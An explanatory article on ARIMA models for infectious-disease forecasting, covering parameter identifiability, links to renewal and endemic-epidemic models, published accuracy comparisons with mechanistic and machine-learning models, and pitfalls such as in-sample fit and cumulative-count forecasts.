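
The decimals stand for exact thirds and sixths. The two models are identical, although their leading coefficients make the second series look far more persistent. In backshift notation, both sides of the second equation contain the factor (1 − 0.5B), and cancelling it leaves the first equation.

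Exact cancellation is rare in fitted models, but near-cancellation causes almost the same trouble. In an ARMA(1,1) model, near-cancellation occurs when φ + θ is close to zero. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely data can determine the coefficients. McLeod (2016), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Nonsingular Fisher Information Matrix in ARMA Models*, proves that this matrix is singular exactly when the autoregressive and moving-average parts share a factor that cancels. *Time-Varying Multi-Seasonal ARMA Models* (2026) suggests that near-cancellation may also make coefficients harder to identify when they change over time.

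Suppose one analyst reports φ = 0.9 and θ = −0.85 for weekly growth rates, and another reports φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.45. In both models, only 5% of a surprise in growth carries over to the following week, although the first pair looks like strong persistence and the second like moderate persistence. The correlation between successive growth rates is about 0.06 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, and a year of weekly data is too little to tell those values apart.

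Models of different orders can also fit about equally well and still give different forecasts. For example, an autoregressive term with φ = 0.4 and a moving-average term with θ = 0.5 both produce a correlation of 0.4 between successive growth rates. The models differ mainly in the correlation between growth rates two weeks apart, which is 0.16 in the autoregressive model and zero in the moving-average model. That difference is too small to detect in 56 observations. After weekly admissions of 100, 130 and 165, the autoregressive forecast levels off at 193. The moving-average forecast levels off at 174, assuming no forecast error before the first growth rate.

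The number of differences can matter more. With 40 weeks of data, an analyst can rarely tell whether φ is 0.9 or 1, and a φ of 1 amounts to differencing again. From the same three counts, the forecast for week four is 345 admissions if φ is 0.9 and 428 if it is 1. This choice can easily go unexamined. Mole and Palaoag's test indicated that their dengue series needed no differencing, but all three of their candidate models differenced it once. That choice alone changes where the long-run forecast settles.

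The estimates can also vary with the software, because the likelihood can have several peaks and the standard R and Python routines start their search from a single point. Wheeler and Ionides simulated 36,000 series of 50 to 1,000 observations and gave the software the correct model orders. It missed the best fit in at least 20.8% of cases, and in 55.1% of cases with 50 observations, three autoregressive terms and three moving-average terms. Starting from several random points reduces the problem, and their version took an average of 0.6 seconds per model. If a model has a higher likelihood than a larger model that contains it, the search for the larger model's best fit has failed.

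### Following the calculation and explaining the cause

Even a reader who has followed every step of an ARIMA forecast cannot use it to work out what a vaccine or a school closure would do, because no coefficient represents contacts or immunity. If schools close and admissions fall, the model will have a run of negative innovations, and refitting it may change φ. A lower φ means that growth has become less persistent, which could happen for many reasons.

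The renewal equation can represent such a change. If vaccination makes 30% of people immune and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the reproduction number in the three-day example falls from 2 to 1.4, and expected new cases fall from 160 to 112. The 30% still has to come from vaccine studies and coverage records. Representing interventions matters because a forecast can change the outcome. Lauer and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a forecast prompts an intervention that prevents the predicted outbreak, so the forecast looks wrong. They suggest producing forecasts under several intervention scenarios, for which mechanistic models may be best suited, but warn that the results rest on very strong assumptions.

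Unlike φ, an estimate of the reproduction number also shows whether an epidemic tends to grow (above 1) or shrink (below 1), whatever the size of the outbreak. The number combines immunity, interventions and behaviour, as *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) notes, so one cannot tell from a fall which of them changed.

It also depends on assumptions about how the disease progresses. *On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) proves that the renewal equation and compartmental models give the same reproduction number under homogeneous mixing, provided both are correctly specified. The generation interval therefore carries these assumptions, although many analysts treat it as a neutral input. In the earlier example, 44% daily growth meant a reproduction number of 2 or 1.44, depending only on the interval chosen.

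A mechanistic model does not establish cause by itself either. An analyst can add a variable for school closure to an ARIMA model, and Bhatt and colleagues do something similar by letting interventions change the reproduction number. In both cases, the estimated effect may include the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Bhatt and colleagues found a correlation above 85% between government measures and population mobility, so their separate effects are hard to identify. They also warn that without a well-chosen infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die), their model may attribute the same changes in deaths to either immunity or interventions. The model's advantage is that it makes these competing explanations explicit, so researchers can test them against other evidence, such as antibody surveys.

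### Endemic-epidemic models

Held, Meyer and colleagues have developed a class of models that lies between ARIMA and a full transmission model. Bracher and Held (2019), in *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction*, write the expected count for a single region as

λ(t) = ν + ρ × [u₁ y(t−1) + u₂ y(t−2) + …]

Here ρ replaces the original φ, to distinguish it from the ARIMA coefficient. The endemic part, ν, covers infections that do not come from earlier observed cases, such as those caught while travelling. The epidemic part covers the rest. The weights u must be positive and add up to 1. The model works on counts directly, without logs or differencing. Both ν and ρ can vary with the season or with measured factors such as vaccination coverage.

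Suppose ν is 10, ρ is 0.8, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last three weeks had 100, 80 and 60 cases. The weighted sum is 90, so the model predicts 72 cases from recent transmission and 10 from elsewhere.

When the weights match the distribution of the serial interval, the time from symptom onset in one case to symptom onset in a person they infect, ρ is the effective reproduction number. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (Bracher and Held, 2020) works this out for weights that shrink by a constant proportion at each lag. In ARMA terms, the reproduction number is then (φ + θ)/(1 + θ) and the mean serial interval is 1/(1 + θ). For weekly counts with φ = 0.9 and θ = −0.5, each case leads to 0.8 others on average, with a mean serial interval of two weeks. An ARMA model of undifferenced counts can therefore have an epidemiological interpretation,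 provided the weights are positive and the assumptions about the serial interval hold.

The constraints do not appear to harm the forecasts. For dengue in San Juan, Puerto Rico, the 2019 study compared weights governed by a single parameter with positive weights that were otherwise estimated freely. The free weights did not improve the forecasts. For norovirus and rotavirus in Berlin, the best endemic-epidemic models also outperformed a related time-series model that allows negative dependence on the past.

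The fitted weights are harder to interpret biologically. For dengue, published estimates of the serial interval distribution assign no probability to the first week and 42.5% to the third, but the fitted parametric weights were largest in the first week and declined from there. A model using the published weights fitted the data worse than one using only the previous week's data, and its one-week-ahead forecasts were considerably worse. In Berlin, the fitted weights for norovirus and rotavirus were similar even though their serial intervals differ (3 to 4 days for norovirus, 5 to 6 days for rotavirus). Bracher and Held suggest that factors such as weather and incomplete reporting also affect the weights.

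Underreporting also affects ρ. The 2020 paper shows that models with different reporting probabilities can fit almost equally well, so the analyst needs outside evidence on how many cases go unreported. Assuming that every case is reported biases the estimated reproduction number downwards.

### What defenders of ARIMA can claim

The case for ARIMA is strongest when colleagues need to be able to check the forecast. If the hospital network discovers that the latest count was 150 instead of 165, anyone can recalculate the forecast as 150 × (150/130)^0.6, or 163 admissions. A reproduction-number forecast requires a generation interval, assumptions about delays and a rule for future transmission, any of which may be wrong. Steyn and colleagues cite a review that found 54 papers modifying EpiEstim, perhaps the most popular program for estimating the reproduction number, to deal with such problems.

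Having few parameters also helps when the series is short. An ARIMA(1,1,0) was used for COVID-19 incidence in the ensemble study partly because, without a constant, it has only φ and σ to estimate. The choice of orders remains ambiguous, but a model this small avoids the nearly cancelling pairs of AR and MA terms that can occur in larger models.

It is also easy to check whether an ARIMA model's errors are unusually large. If 230 patients arrive when the forecast was 190, the error on the log scale is 0.19, or about 1.3 standard deviations when σ is 0.15. The model implies that arrivals exceed the forecast by at least this much about one week in ten. Three such weeks in a row would have a probability of about one in a thousand, which is a good reason to stop trusting the fitted coefficients. The analyst cannot tell from the size and direction of the errors whether a new variant, the start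 of the school term or a change in testing caused them.

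## How accurate ARIMA forecasts have been against other models

Head-to-head tests mostly show that ARIMA models are about as accurate as the alternatives when forecasting one or two weeks ahead. At three weeks and beyond, the results are mixed, and no family of models has consistently been the most accurate. The tests are less comparable than they look because researchers use the name ARIMA for very different models, from a model of logged cases with weekday terms to an undifferenced model tuned on a single simulated outbreak.

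### Against renewal models in six US states

Banholzer and colleagues ran the most direct test of an ARIMA model against models built on the renewal equation. They used daily COVID-19 cases from Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York in the first year of the pandemic. Every Sunday for 51 weeks, they fitted a seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) model and four others to the previous 56 days and forecast the next 14. Two of the other models were statistical: Prophet, a Facebook tool that fits a trend whose slope can change at certain dates, and a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method in which nearby days resemble each other more than distant ones. The remaining two were mechanistic models that use the renewal equation. EpiEstim estimates the reproduction number over the last week and applies it to the days ahead. EpiNow2 works similarly but also models weekday effects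 and the delay between infection and report.

They scored weekly totals with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the whole forecast distribution is from the outcome. The WIS approximates the CRPS using prediction intervals. They computed the score on the logs of incidence, so a forecast that is 20% too high gets the same penalty in a quiet week as at a peak.

The Gaussian process scored best and Prophet worst, with SARIMA, EpiEstim and EpiNow2 close together in between. Two weeks ahead, the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA was not statistically significant. SARIMA did well considering that it used less information than the renewal models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2. Both renewal models used published estimates of the generation interval of SARS-CoV-2, and EpiNow2 also used estimates of the incubation period and the reporting delay, but this information did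 not measurably improve the forecasts. Banholzer and colleagues limit that conclusion to short-term forecasts and still consider mechanistic models important for questions such as the effect of vaccines or a new variant.

SARIMA did worse on its prediction intervals. Its 50% and 95% intervals contained the outcome less often than they should have, as did those of EpiEstim and Prophet. EpiNow2's intervals covered the outcomes well but were so wide that they were less informative. In Arizona, the January 2021 peak fell outside SARIMA's intervals even one week ahead. Two weeks ahead, most of the models overestimated that peak and missed the decline after it, so modeling how infection spreads did not predict the turning point either.

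They also tested how well each model predicted surges, which they defined as a rise of more than 25% in weekly incidence. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher surge probability to a week that turned out to be a surge than to one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. After they dropped weeks with fewer than 70 cases per 100,000 people, a quarter of the remaining weeks were surges. All three statistical models beat both renewal models, and Prophet had the highest AUC despite having the worst CRPS. The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a model that exaggerates every rise can still rank the weeks correctly.

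All five models probably look better in this test than they would have been in use, for two reasons. The test used case counts as they stood in January 2022, after health agencies had revised them, whereas a forecaster in 2020 would have had incomplete counts for the latest days. It also compared the version of each model that scored best over the whole test, although Banholzer and colleagues report that the choice of version made only a marginal difference.

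### How the ranking changes with the horizon

Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, tested forecasts up to four weeks ahead, which shows how ARIMA performs beyond two weeks. They forecast the CDC's index of viral activity in wastewater for the whole country and for four regions. Infected people shed the virus in stool, so sewage can track an epidemic without anyone taking a test. From March 2022 to September 2024, they made 133 weekly sets of forecasts with 11 models, refitting each one to the latest ten weeks of data.

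ARIMA's main competitor was the sub-epidemic framework, which describes an epidemic as a sum of overlapping waves, each following a growth curve that levels off. The strongest version averaged the three best-fitting sub-epidemic models with equal weight. The table gives the mean WIS of both methods in three areas.

| Area | ARIMA, week 1 | Ensemble, week 1 | ARIMA, week 2 | Ensemble, week 2 | ARIMA, week 3 | Ensemble, week 3 |
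|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| South | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Northeast | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Nationally, ARIMA was the most accurate model one and two weeks ahead, then fell behind. In the South it still led at four weeks. In the Northeast its error rose by more than two thirds between the two-week and three-week forecasts. Most of the other gaps are small, and the leading models' scores varied enough between forecasts to overlap a good deal. In the Northeast, ARIMA even scored slightly better two weeks ahead than one week ahead, which suggests that chance has a considerable effect on these averages.

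Alhassan and colleagues suggest several reasons why the Northeast is hard to forecast, including old sewers where rainwater dilutes the samples. Their skill scores compare each model with a straight line through the last ten weeks, so they do not show whether any of the 11 models beat a forecast that repeats the latest value.

ARIMA probably becomes less accurate relative to the sub-epidemic models at longer horizons because its central forecast for a rising epidemic is usually a plateau or further growth, which is wrong if the epidemic peaks before the target date. In a wave with one peak, this affects one weekly forecast at a one-week horizon and four at a four-week horizon. The sub-epidemic models can forecast a decline because they limit the size of each wave.

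*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) tested the effect of the horizon on a much larger scale. The researchers used Covasim, a program that simulates COVID-19 transmission person by person, in a population of one million. They produced 324 outbreaks by halving or doubling four properties of the disease and applying four patterns of mobility, including lockdowns. Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of patients in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead. The researchers removed points with fewer than ten patients, which would have favoured models that predict that nothing happens, and kept 2,549 test points.

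The table compares ARIMA with a baseline that repeats the average of the last seven days and with three mechanistic models. Two of these, SIRH2 and SIRH3, add a hospital compartment to the SIR model and differ in which recovery rate is fixed in advance. The third, SEIR-Mob, also uses mobility data. The rank runs from 0 (always the best) to 1 (always the worst). The percentage errors leave out each model's worst 5% of forecasts.

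| Model | WIS rank, 7 days | WIS rank, 14 days | Error, 7 days | Error, 14 days | Error on real data, 7 days | Error on real data, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.31 | 0.36 | 32% | 135% | 22% | 48% |
| Seven-day average | 0.62 | 0.56 | 55% | 100% | 26% | 38% |
| SIRH2 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 37% | 57% | 18% | 31% |
| SIRH3 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 24% | 47% | 25% | 53% |
| SEIR-Mob | 0.38 | 0.37 | 21% | 41% | 21% | 44% |

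On the simulated outbreaks, every mechanistic model ranked better at 14 days than at 7, while every autoregressive model ranked worse. The changes were modest, and ARIMA still ranked about as well at 14 days as the best mechanistic models. It looks much worse by average percentage error, which was 135%, higher than the baseline's.

A model can rank well and still have a high average error, because its rank depends on how often it beats the others, while its average error also depends on how large its misses are. Suppose one model is 10% off in nine forecasts and 500% off in the tenth, and another is always 30% off. The first is more accurate nine times out of ten, but its average error is 59%. Percentage error also tends to be larger for overestimates. A forecast of 300 patients when 100 are in hospital is 200% off, while a forecast of 100 when there are 300 is 67% off. An underestimate can't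 be more than 100% off unless the forecast is negative, so an average above 100% points to large overestimates.

The choice of ARIMA model may explain these results. Béchade and colleagues used an ARIMA(3,0,3), which they selected by trying combinations on one simulated outbreak. This model has no differencing, so its forecasts tend to return to the average level of the outbreak so far. Late in an outbreak, that average is far above the current number of patients. Béchade and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that autoregressive models generally ranked better when transmission was high than when it was low.

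Simulation gives hundreds of separate outbreaks, whereas real forecast archives mostly cover many places going through the same epidemic. But it also biases the comparison. Covasim is mechanistic, so its epidemics end for the same reasons as those in an SIR model, and the simulated hospitals reported every patient immediately and without error. Prior knowledge of the disease seems to have mattered less. The SIRH model given both true recovery rates did slightly better on WIS than the version that estimated them, but its point forecasts had larger errors.

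They then ran the same models on 2020 hospital data from Sweden, France, the Czech Republic, Belgium and the United States. Percentage errors were smaller than on the simulated outbreaks, both for ARIMA and for the baseline, which was the average of the past seven days. ARIMA's error was four percentage points smaller than the baseline's at seven days but ten points larger at 14 days, when only SIRH2 and an ensemble that takes the median of all the forecasts had smaller errors than the baseline. The advantage of mechanistic models at the longer horizon also faded, with some of their WIS ranks rising slightly and others falling. Five countries in one year are a small sample, but they give little reason to think that mechanistic models overtake ARIMA after one week in real data.

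### Mpox, meningococcal disease and mosquito-borne viruses

Outside COVID-19 and influenza, ARIMA has usually been the benchmark in studies that propose another model. Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, tested 12 models on the 2022–23 mpox epidemic, forecasting weekly cases one to four weeks ahead for seven countries and the world, mostly from the previous 11 weeks of data. Two sub-epidemic frameworks performed best in most places. The weighted interval score (WIS) of the best of these models was 23% to 30% lower than ARIMA's in Brazil and 55% to 71% lower in Germany, depending on the horizon.

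France was the exception, with ARIMA coming first in 15 of the 16 combinations of score and horizon. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that the French epidemic had two peaks joined by long, nearly straight stretches, which suit a linear model. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Across all the countries, the standard statistical models did best most often while cases were rising, and the sub-epidemic ensembles did best afterwards. This pattern would be expected if ARIMA's main weakness is that it cannot anticipate a decline, although some phases contained only a few forecasts.

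The study covers the US epidemic twice, using counts from the CDC and from the website Our World in Data. On the Our World in Data series, an unweighted ensemble of sub-epidemic models beat the other models in 94% of comparisons, and its interval scores for 95% intervals were 28% to 71% better than ARIMA's. On the CDC series, a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve through time, won most comparisons, and ARIMA had better interval scores than the same ensemble at every horizon. Both series count laboratory-confirmed cases in one country, but the difference in how the two organisations compiled them was enough to reverse the ranking of ARIMA and the ensemble on interval score.

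In this study, software chose the ARIMA model's orders automatically. The model used case counts without a log transformation, and any negative forecasts were set to zero. With 11 observations, any correlation between −0.59 and 0.59 could easily be due to chance, so the software had little evidence for choosing the orders. The sub-epidemic models, by contrast, had a developer involved: Gerardo Chowell, who introduced the framework with several colleagues, co-authored both the mpox study and the wastewater study. This difference doesn't invalidate the comparison, since many health departments would use ARIMA this way, but it leaves open how well a carefully built ARIMA would have done.

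Mechanistic models had a clearer advantage over longer horizons. Cascante-Vega, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, forecast monthly US cases of this rare and dangerous bacterial infection one to six months ahead. Many people carry the bacterium but few fall ill, so their models divide the population into non-carriers, carriers and patients. One model kept transmission constant, another varied contact between people with the season, and the third varied the chance that a carrier falls ill. All three had smaller errors than the ARIMA model at every horizon and beat a SARIMA model over the whole study period.

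The intervals of the ARIMA and SARIMA models were too wide here, whereas Banholzer and colleagues found intervals that were too narrow. One likely reason is that Cascante-Vega and colleagues fixed d at 1. When a model has one difference and no other terms, the standard deviation of its forecast six months ahead is √6, or about 2.4, times that of its forecast for next month. This fits poorly with a disease that returns to about the same level every year. The point forecasts support this explanation, since the mechanistic model without seasonal variation did about as well as the other two. Its advantage may therefore have come more from having a stable level to return to than from the details of transmission.

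Yu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Key Factors in Predicting Chikungunya and Zika Transmission*, found a smaller difference. They studied weekly case reports from outbreaks of the two mosquito-borne viruses in nine regions of French Polynesia and the French West Indies. In rolling forecasts, their model, which includes infected mosquitoes, temperature and rainfall, was about as accurate as ARIMA for chikungunya and slightly more accurate for Zika. They compared only mean absolute error, which does not assess prediction intervals. They also chose their model from eight versions by fitting them to the same outbreaks, which gave it some advantage. The need for weather data and assumptions about mosquitoes is hard to justify on accuracy alone, but the model also estimates how transmissible each virus was in each region.

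### Ten seasons of influenza forecasts

The FluSight programme has the longest record of forecasts that teams submitted before anyone knew the outcome. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight* (2026) covers ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25 and compares statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models. In the six seasons up to 2019–20, when the target was the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. In the four later seasons, when the target was hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

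This evidence benefits from real-time data and real competition, but it is weaker evidence about ARIMA than it appears from the group labels. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* classified that season's models by words in their descriptions. A model counted as mechanistic if its description contained a word such as "SEIR" or "renewal", and as machine learning if it contained one such as "neural" or "Bayesian". The statistical group included models whose descriptions mentioned ARIMA, regression or a random walk, as well as every model that fitted neither of the other groups. A model could belong to several groups, so the Bayesian SARIMA that Banholzer and colleagues used would count as both statistical and machine learning.

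In that season, the naive baseline beat nine of the 28 models that met the agency's criteria. Only one model, Flusion, beat the ensemble. Most of the difficulty came at the same stages as in the COVID-19 studies. The ensemble's 50% intervals missed the rise in November 2023 and the decline in January 2024, and the models' coverage was lowest in the week of the national peak.

### Autoregression inside the leading systems

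Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much an autoregressive model contributed to Flusion, a combination of three forecasters. Two use gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. The third is the autoregressive model, which uses the last eight weeks of data and an extra term for the weeks around Christmas. It models the fourth root of admissions per 100,000 people without differencing, so it is closer to an ARIMA(8,0,0) than to the models most analysts would fit to a single series.

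The most important difference from an ordinary ARIMA is that it pools data across states. Hospitals had reported only one normal influenza season through the new national system, which is too little to estimate eight coefficients for each state, so Ray and colleagues estimated one set of coefficients for all states and let only the size of the innovations vary by state. After the season, they reran the parts separately, using the data that had been available each week. The table shows the WIS of several versions relative to the naive baseline.

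| Model | Training data | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Flusion, all three parts | as below | 0.622 |
| Gradient boosting | three influenza data sources, all places together | 0.625 |
| Gradient boosting | three influenza data sources, each state separately | 0.780 |
| Autoregression | hospital admissions only, all places together | 0.815 |
| Gradient boosting | hospital admissions only, all places together | 0.857 |
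| Naive baseline | hospital admissions only | 1.000 |

The autoregression improved on the baseline by 18.5%, and Ray and colleagues calculate that it would have placed third among all the contributing models if submitted alone. Its 95% intervals contained 91.7% of outcomes, which is better than many of the other entries. The gradient boosting model was far more accurate, but only when it was also trained on two older influenza data sources. When both were trained only on hospital admissions, the autoregression was more accurate. Adding the autoregression to the gradient boosting model improved the score only slightly, from 0.625 to 0.618. These results come from a single season, and the autoregression might have done better if it had also used the older sources.

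Simple autoregressions also did well on COVID-19 the following winter. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the 2024–25 season and reported a mean WIS of 35.2 for the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, 37.8 for the best individual model, and 44.8 for its own submission. The best individual model, UMass-ar6_pooled, appears from its name to be an autoregression with six lags and coefficients shared across states. Another of Delphi's models, an autoregression trained on the matching weeks of earlier seasons with emergency department visits as an extra input, would have beaten the ensemble.

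For influenza, the group's pure autoregressive forecasts were seriously flawed because they predicted the downturn far too early. The hospital network with 100, 130 and 165 admissions shows how this can happen. Suppose an autoregression is fitted to the undifferenced log counts, with a long-run level of 50 admissions and φ = 0.9. Each week's forecast closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 50 on the log scale, so the model predicts a decline in the middle of a surge, with 146, 132, 119 and 109 admissions over the next four weeks. The ARIMA(1,1,0) model with φ = 0.6 predicts 190, 207, 218 and 225, and its forecasts never turn down. Delphi lists fitting to differences or using the growth rate as an input among its ideas for the future.

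Autoregression does not always become less useful at longer horizons. In the group's influenza forecasts, models with an autoregressive component generally lost accuracy more slowly than the others as the horizon grew. For COVID-19, however, the autoregression that used emergency visits did comparatively worse at longer horizons.

Machine-learning papers often use ARIMA as a benchmark, as the 2026 wastewater study *EpiFlow* does. An improvement over ARIMA is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the orders, transformation and training window and includes a naive baseline. In the European and US hospital data of Béchade and colleagues, a new method could have beaten ARIMA at 14 days and still have been worse than using last week's average as the forecast. The Flusion experiment is more informative because it compared the two methods on the same data and then changed one thing at a time.

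### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the ARIMA models themselves. The studies that compared ARIMA with something else fitted it in quite different ways.

| Study | Model | Data | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banholzer and colleagues | SARIMA(1,0,1)(0,1,0), period 7 | log of daily cases, 56 days | CRPS on logs |
| Béchade and colleagues | ARIMA(3,0,3) | daily hospital patients, whole outbreak so far | ranks and percentage error |
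| Bleichrodt and colleagues | orders chosen by software | weekly cases, mostly 11 weeks | WIS and three other measures |
| Alhassan and colleagues | orders chosen by software | weekly wastewater index, 10 weeks | WIS and three other measures |
| Cascante-Vega and colleagues | d = 1, other orders from autocorrelations | monthly cases | WIS and absolute error |
| Ray and colleagues | eight lags, no differencing, shared coefficients | fourth root of weekly admissions per 100,000 | WIS relative to baseline |

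The SARIMA in the six-state study, which had the strongest result against mechanistic models, in effect models weekly growth on the log scale. The ARIMA(3,0,3) that overshot badly in simulation used neither logs nor differences. Nobody has run all these versions on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the studies is due to the model orders. The two forecasts for the hospital network, 109 and 225 admissions after four weeks, suggest that it could be a lot.

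Model rankings can also depend on whether errors are measured on the natural or the log scale. Suppose a model forecasts 1,200 admissions in a peak week when 1,000 patients arrive, and 40 in a quiet week when 20 arrive. On the natural scale the errors are 200 and 20, so the peak dominates the average. On the log scale they are 0.18 and 0.69, so the quiet week counts almost four times as much. Natural-scale scores penalize overshooting at peaks much more than log scores do. Even on one scale, the ranking can depend on whether the score includes the prediction intervals. In the simulated outbreaks, a simple exponential curve was among the best models on point forecasts but among the worst on WIS, because its intervals were sometimes far too wide.

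The studies also differ in whether they used revised data. The six-state, mpox and wastewater studies all used counts that had months or years to be corrected, while the FluSight teams forecast from whatever hospitals had reported by that week. When Delphi gave one of its influenza models the final figures instead of the preliminary ones, the model's score improved by about 20%. The same experiment for COVID-19 made no significant difference. Accuracy figures from revised data are therefore probably too optimistic, by an amount that varies with the disease.

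Clean data may also favour some models over others. Béchade and colleagues delayed the case and mobility data that two of their models used as extra inputs. Both models became less accurate, but the vector autoregression, which extends an autoregressive model to several series at once, worsened more than the mechanistic SEIR-Mob. Random noise in the case counts also made the vector autoregression less accurate. An autoregressive model that matches a mechanistic one on clean data could therefore be less accurate on the delayed, noisy data that health departments have when they make a forecast.

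Accuracy also depends on the team running the model. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight* reports that teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. If experienced teams favour one kind of model, that kind will look better than it is.

A few bad forecasts can largely determine a model's average score. In Delphi's review, the standard deviation of a model's WIS was often larger than its mean. The group's linear extrapolation of the last four weeks was usually close to the truth once the peak had arrived, but Delphi described it as "catastrophically wrong when it's off". Its average influenza scores over the season were appreciably worse than those of most other models.

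## How easy fitting leads to misplaced confidence

In R, one line of code calling auto.arima returns a model order, coefficients and measures of fit, and a second line produces a chart with shaded prediction intervals. All of this comes from the data used to fit the model, so none of it shows how well the model forecasts. It still looks like evidence of accuracy, and published studies have often treated it that way.

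*Insights on United States cumulative measles cases during the 2026 outbreak* (Gondim, Chukwu and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem unusually clearly because it diagnoses much of it. The study fitted four models to annual data from 1996 to 2025 and held back 2026 as a test. Three were count regressions, which predict the running total of reported cases from a time trend and indicators that switch from 0 to 1 in 2014, 2019 and 2025 and stay there. The fourth was an ARIMAX model, an ARIMA model with added explanatory variables. It was fitted to the log of annual cases and had two autoregressive terms, a time trend and an indicator for the outbreak years 2014 and 2025. The three regressions gave nearly identical results, so the table shows them as one.

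| Measure | Count regressions | ARIMAX |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error on the training data | 65 | 341 |
| Cases forecast for the whole of 2026 | 91 | 398 |
| Cases reported by 1 May 2026 | 1,814 | 1,814 |
| Mean absolute error, rolling forecasts for 2016–2025 | 441 | 497 |
| Root mean squared error, same forecasts | 838 | 682 |

### A close fit to the past

The regressions had by far the smaller training error but made the worse forecast for 2026. The 2025 indicator equals 1 in only one training year, so the fitting procedure can choose its coefficient to reproduce the 2025 total exactly. In 2026 the indicator stays at 1, so only the time trend of 0.11% a year adds new cases. That trend adds 91 cases to the total of 82,751 at the end of 2025.

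The ARIMAX forecast depends on its outbreak indicator, which is set to 0 for 2026. The indicator's estimated coefficient is 2.10 on the log scale, so setting it to 1 would have multiplied the forecast by about eight, from 398 cases to about 3,260. Gondim and colleagues could mark 2014 and 2025 as outbreak years because they had seen the counts. A forecaster at the start of 2026 could not have known whether to mark that year, so hindsight lowers the training error of both kinds of model.

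Even without indicators, in-sample measures are a poor way to choose a model. *An Overview of Forecast Analysis with ARIMA Models during the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared nine candidates for Recife, and the best model differed by measure. ARIMA(2,2,2) had the smallest root mean squared error, ARIMA(2,2,1) the smallest mean absolute error and ARIMA(3,2,0) the smallest percentage error. An analyst can also improve the fit by dropping data that the model fits poorly. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Incidence of Notifiable Infectious Diseases* fitted SARIMA models to monthly Chinese data and removed influenza because its large 2019 epidemic had spoiled the fit. The remaining models had R² values (the share of variation that a model reproduces) of 0.82 to 0.90, which the study described as a good fit, but that range excludes the disease that was hardest to predict.

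The rolling test corrects this misplaced confidence. For the measles regressions, it raised the average error from 65 cases to 441. The country averages 111 cases in a year without a major outbreak. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting textbook, suggests keeping about 20% of the data for testing, and at least as many periods as the longest forecast horizon. The analyst also has to repeat every choice at each forecast origin, including the orders, the transformation and any outbreak indicators, so that the forecasts don't benefit from hindsight.

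### Cumulative counts

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers published ARIMA forecasts of COVID-19 for many countries. *An Overview of Forecast Analysis with ARIMA Models during the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites studies of Europe, of South Asia, and of cumulative counts in 16 countries. *COVID-SGIS* (de Lima, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes an early Brazilian example, a web tool that ran auto.arima on cumulative cases for the country and each of its 27 federative units.

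The models were fitted to data up to 5 May 2020 and used to forecast the next six days. On the training data, the correlation between fitted and actual totals was above 0.99 everywhere except the state of Roraima, where it was 0.98. The national forecasts missed the actual totals by only 2.6% to 6.5%. The errors were much larger for daily new cases, calculated by subtracting each day's total from the next.

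| Date | Total, forecast | Total, actual | Error in total | New cases, forecast | New cases, actual | Error in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | 131,001 | 136,689 | −4% | 7,295 | 9,732 | −25% |
| 8 May | 138,295 | 147,093 | −6% | 7,294 | 10,404 | −30% |
| 9 May | 145,589 | 155,329 | −6% | 7,294 | 8,236 | −11% |
| 10 May | 152,883 | 163,509 | −7% | 7,294 | 8,180 | −11% |
| 11 May | 160,178 | 169,733 | −6% | 7,295 | 6,224 | +17% |

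In the state of Pernambuco, the model forecast 2,208 new cases from 7 to 11 May, but health authorities reported 3,887. That forecast was 43% too low, while the forecast of total cases on the last day was off by 13%.

Forecasts of running totals almost always correlate highly with the outcome, since both rise. If a total grows by 10% a day, a forecast that repeats yesterday's total correlates perfectly with today's total, even though it predicts no new cases.

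The flat column of about 7,294 new cases a day comes from the ARIMA(0,2,1) model that the software chose. Differencing a running total once gives new cases, so this is the same as an ARIMA(0,1,1) model of daily cases, or simple exponential smoothing. In 20 of the 27 federative units, the software chose a model without autoregressive terms, and such models forecast the same number of new cases every day from the second day at the latest. A running total rises whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking, so the rising lines in De Lima and colleagues' charts cannot support their conclusion that the models had captured the trend in the curves.

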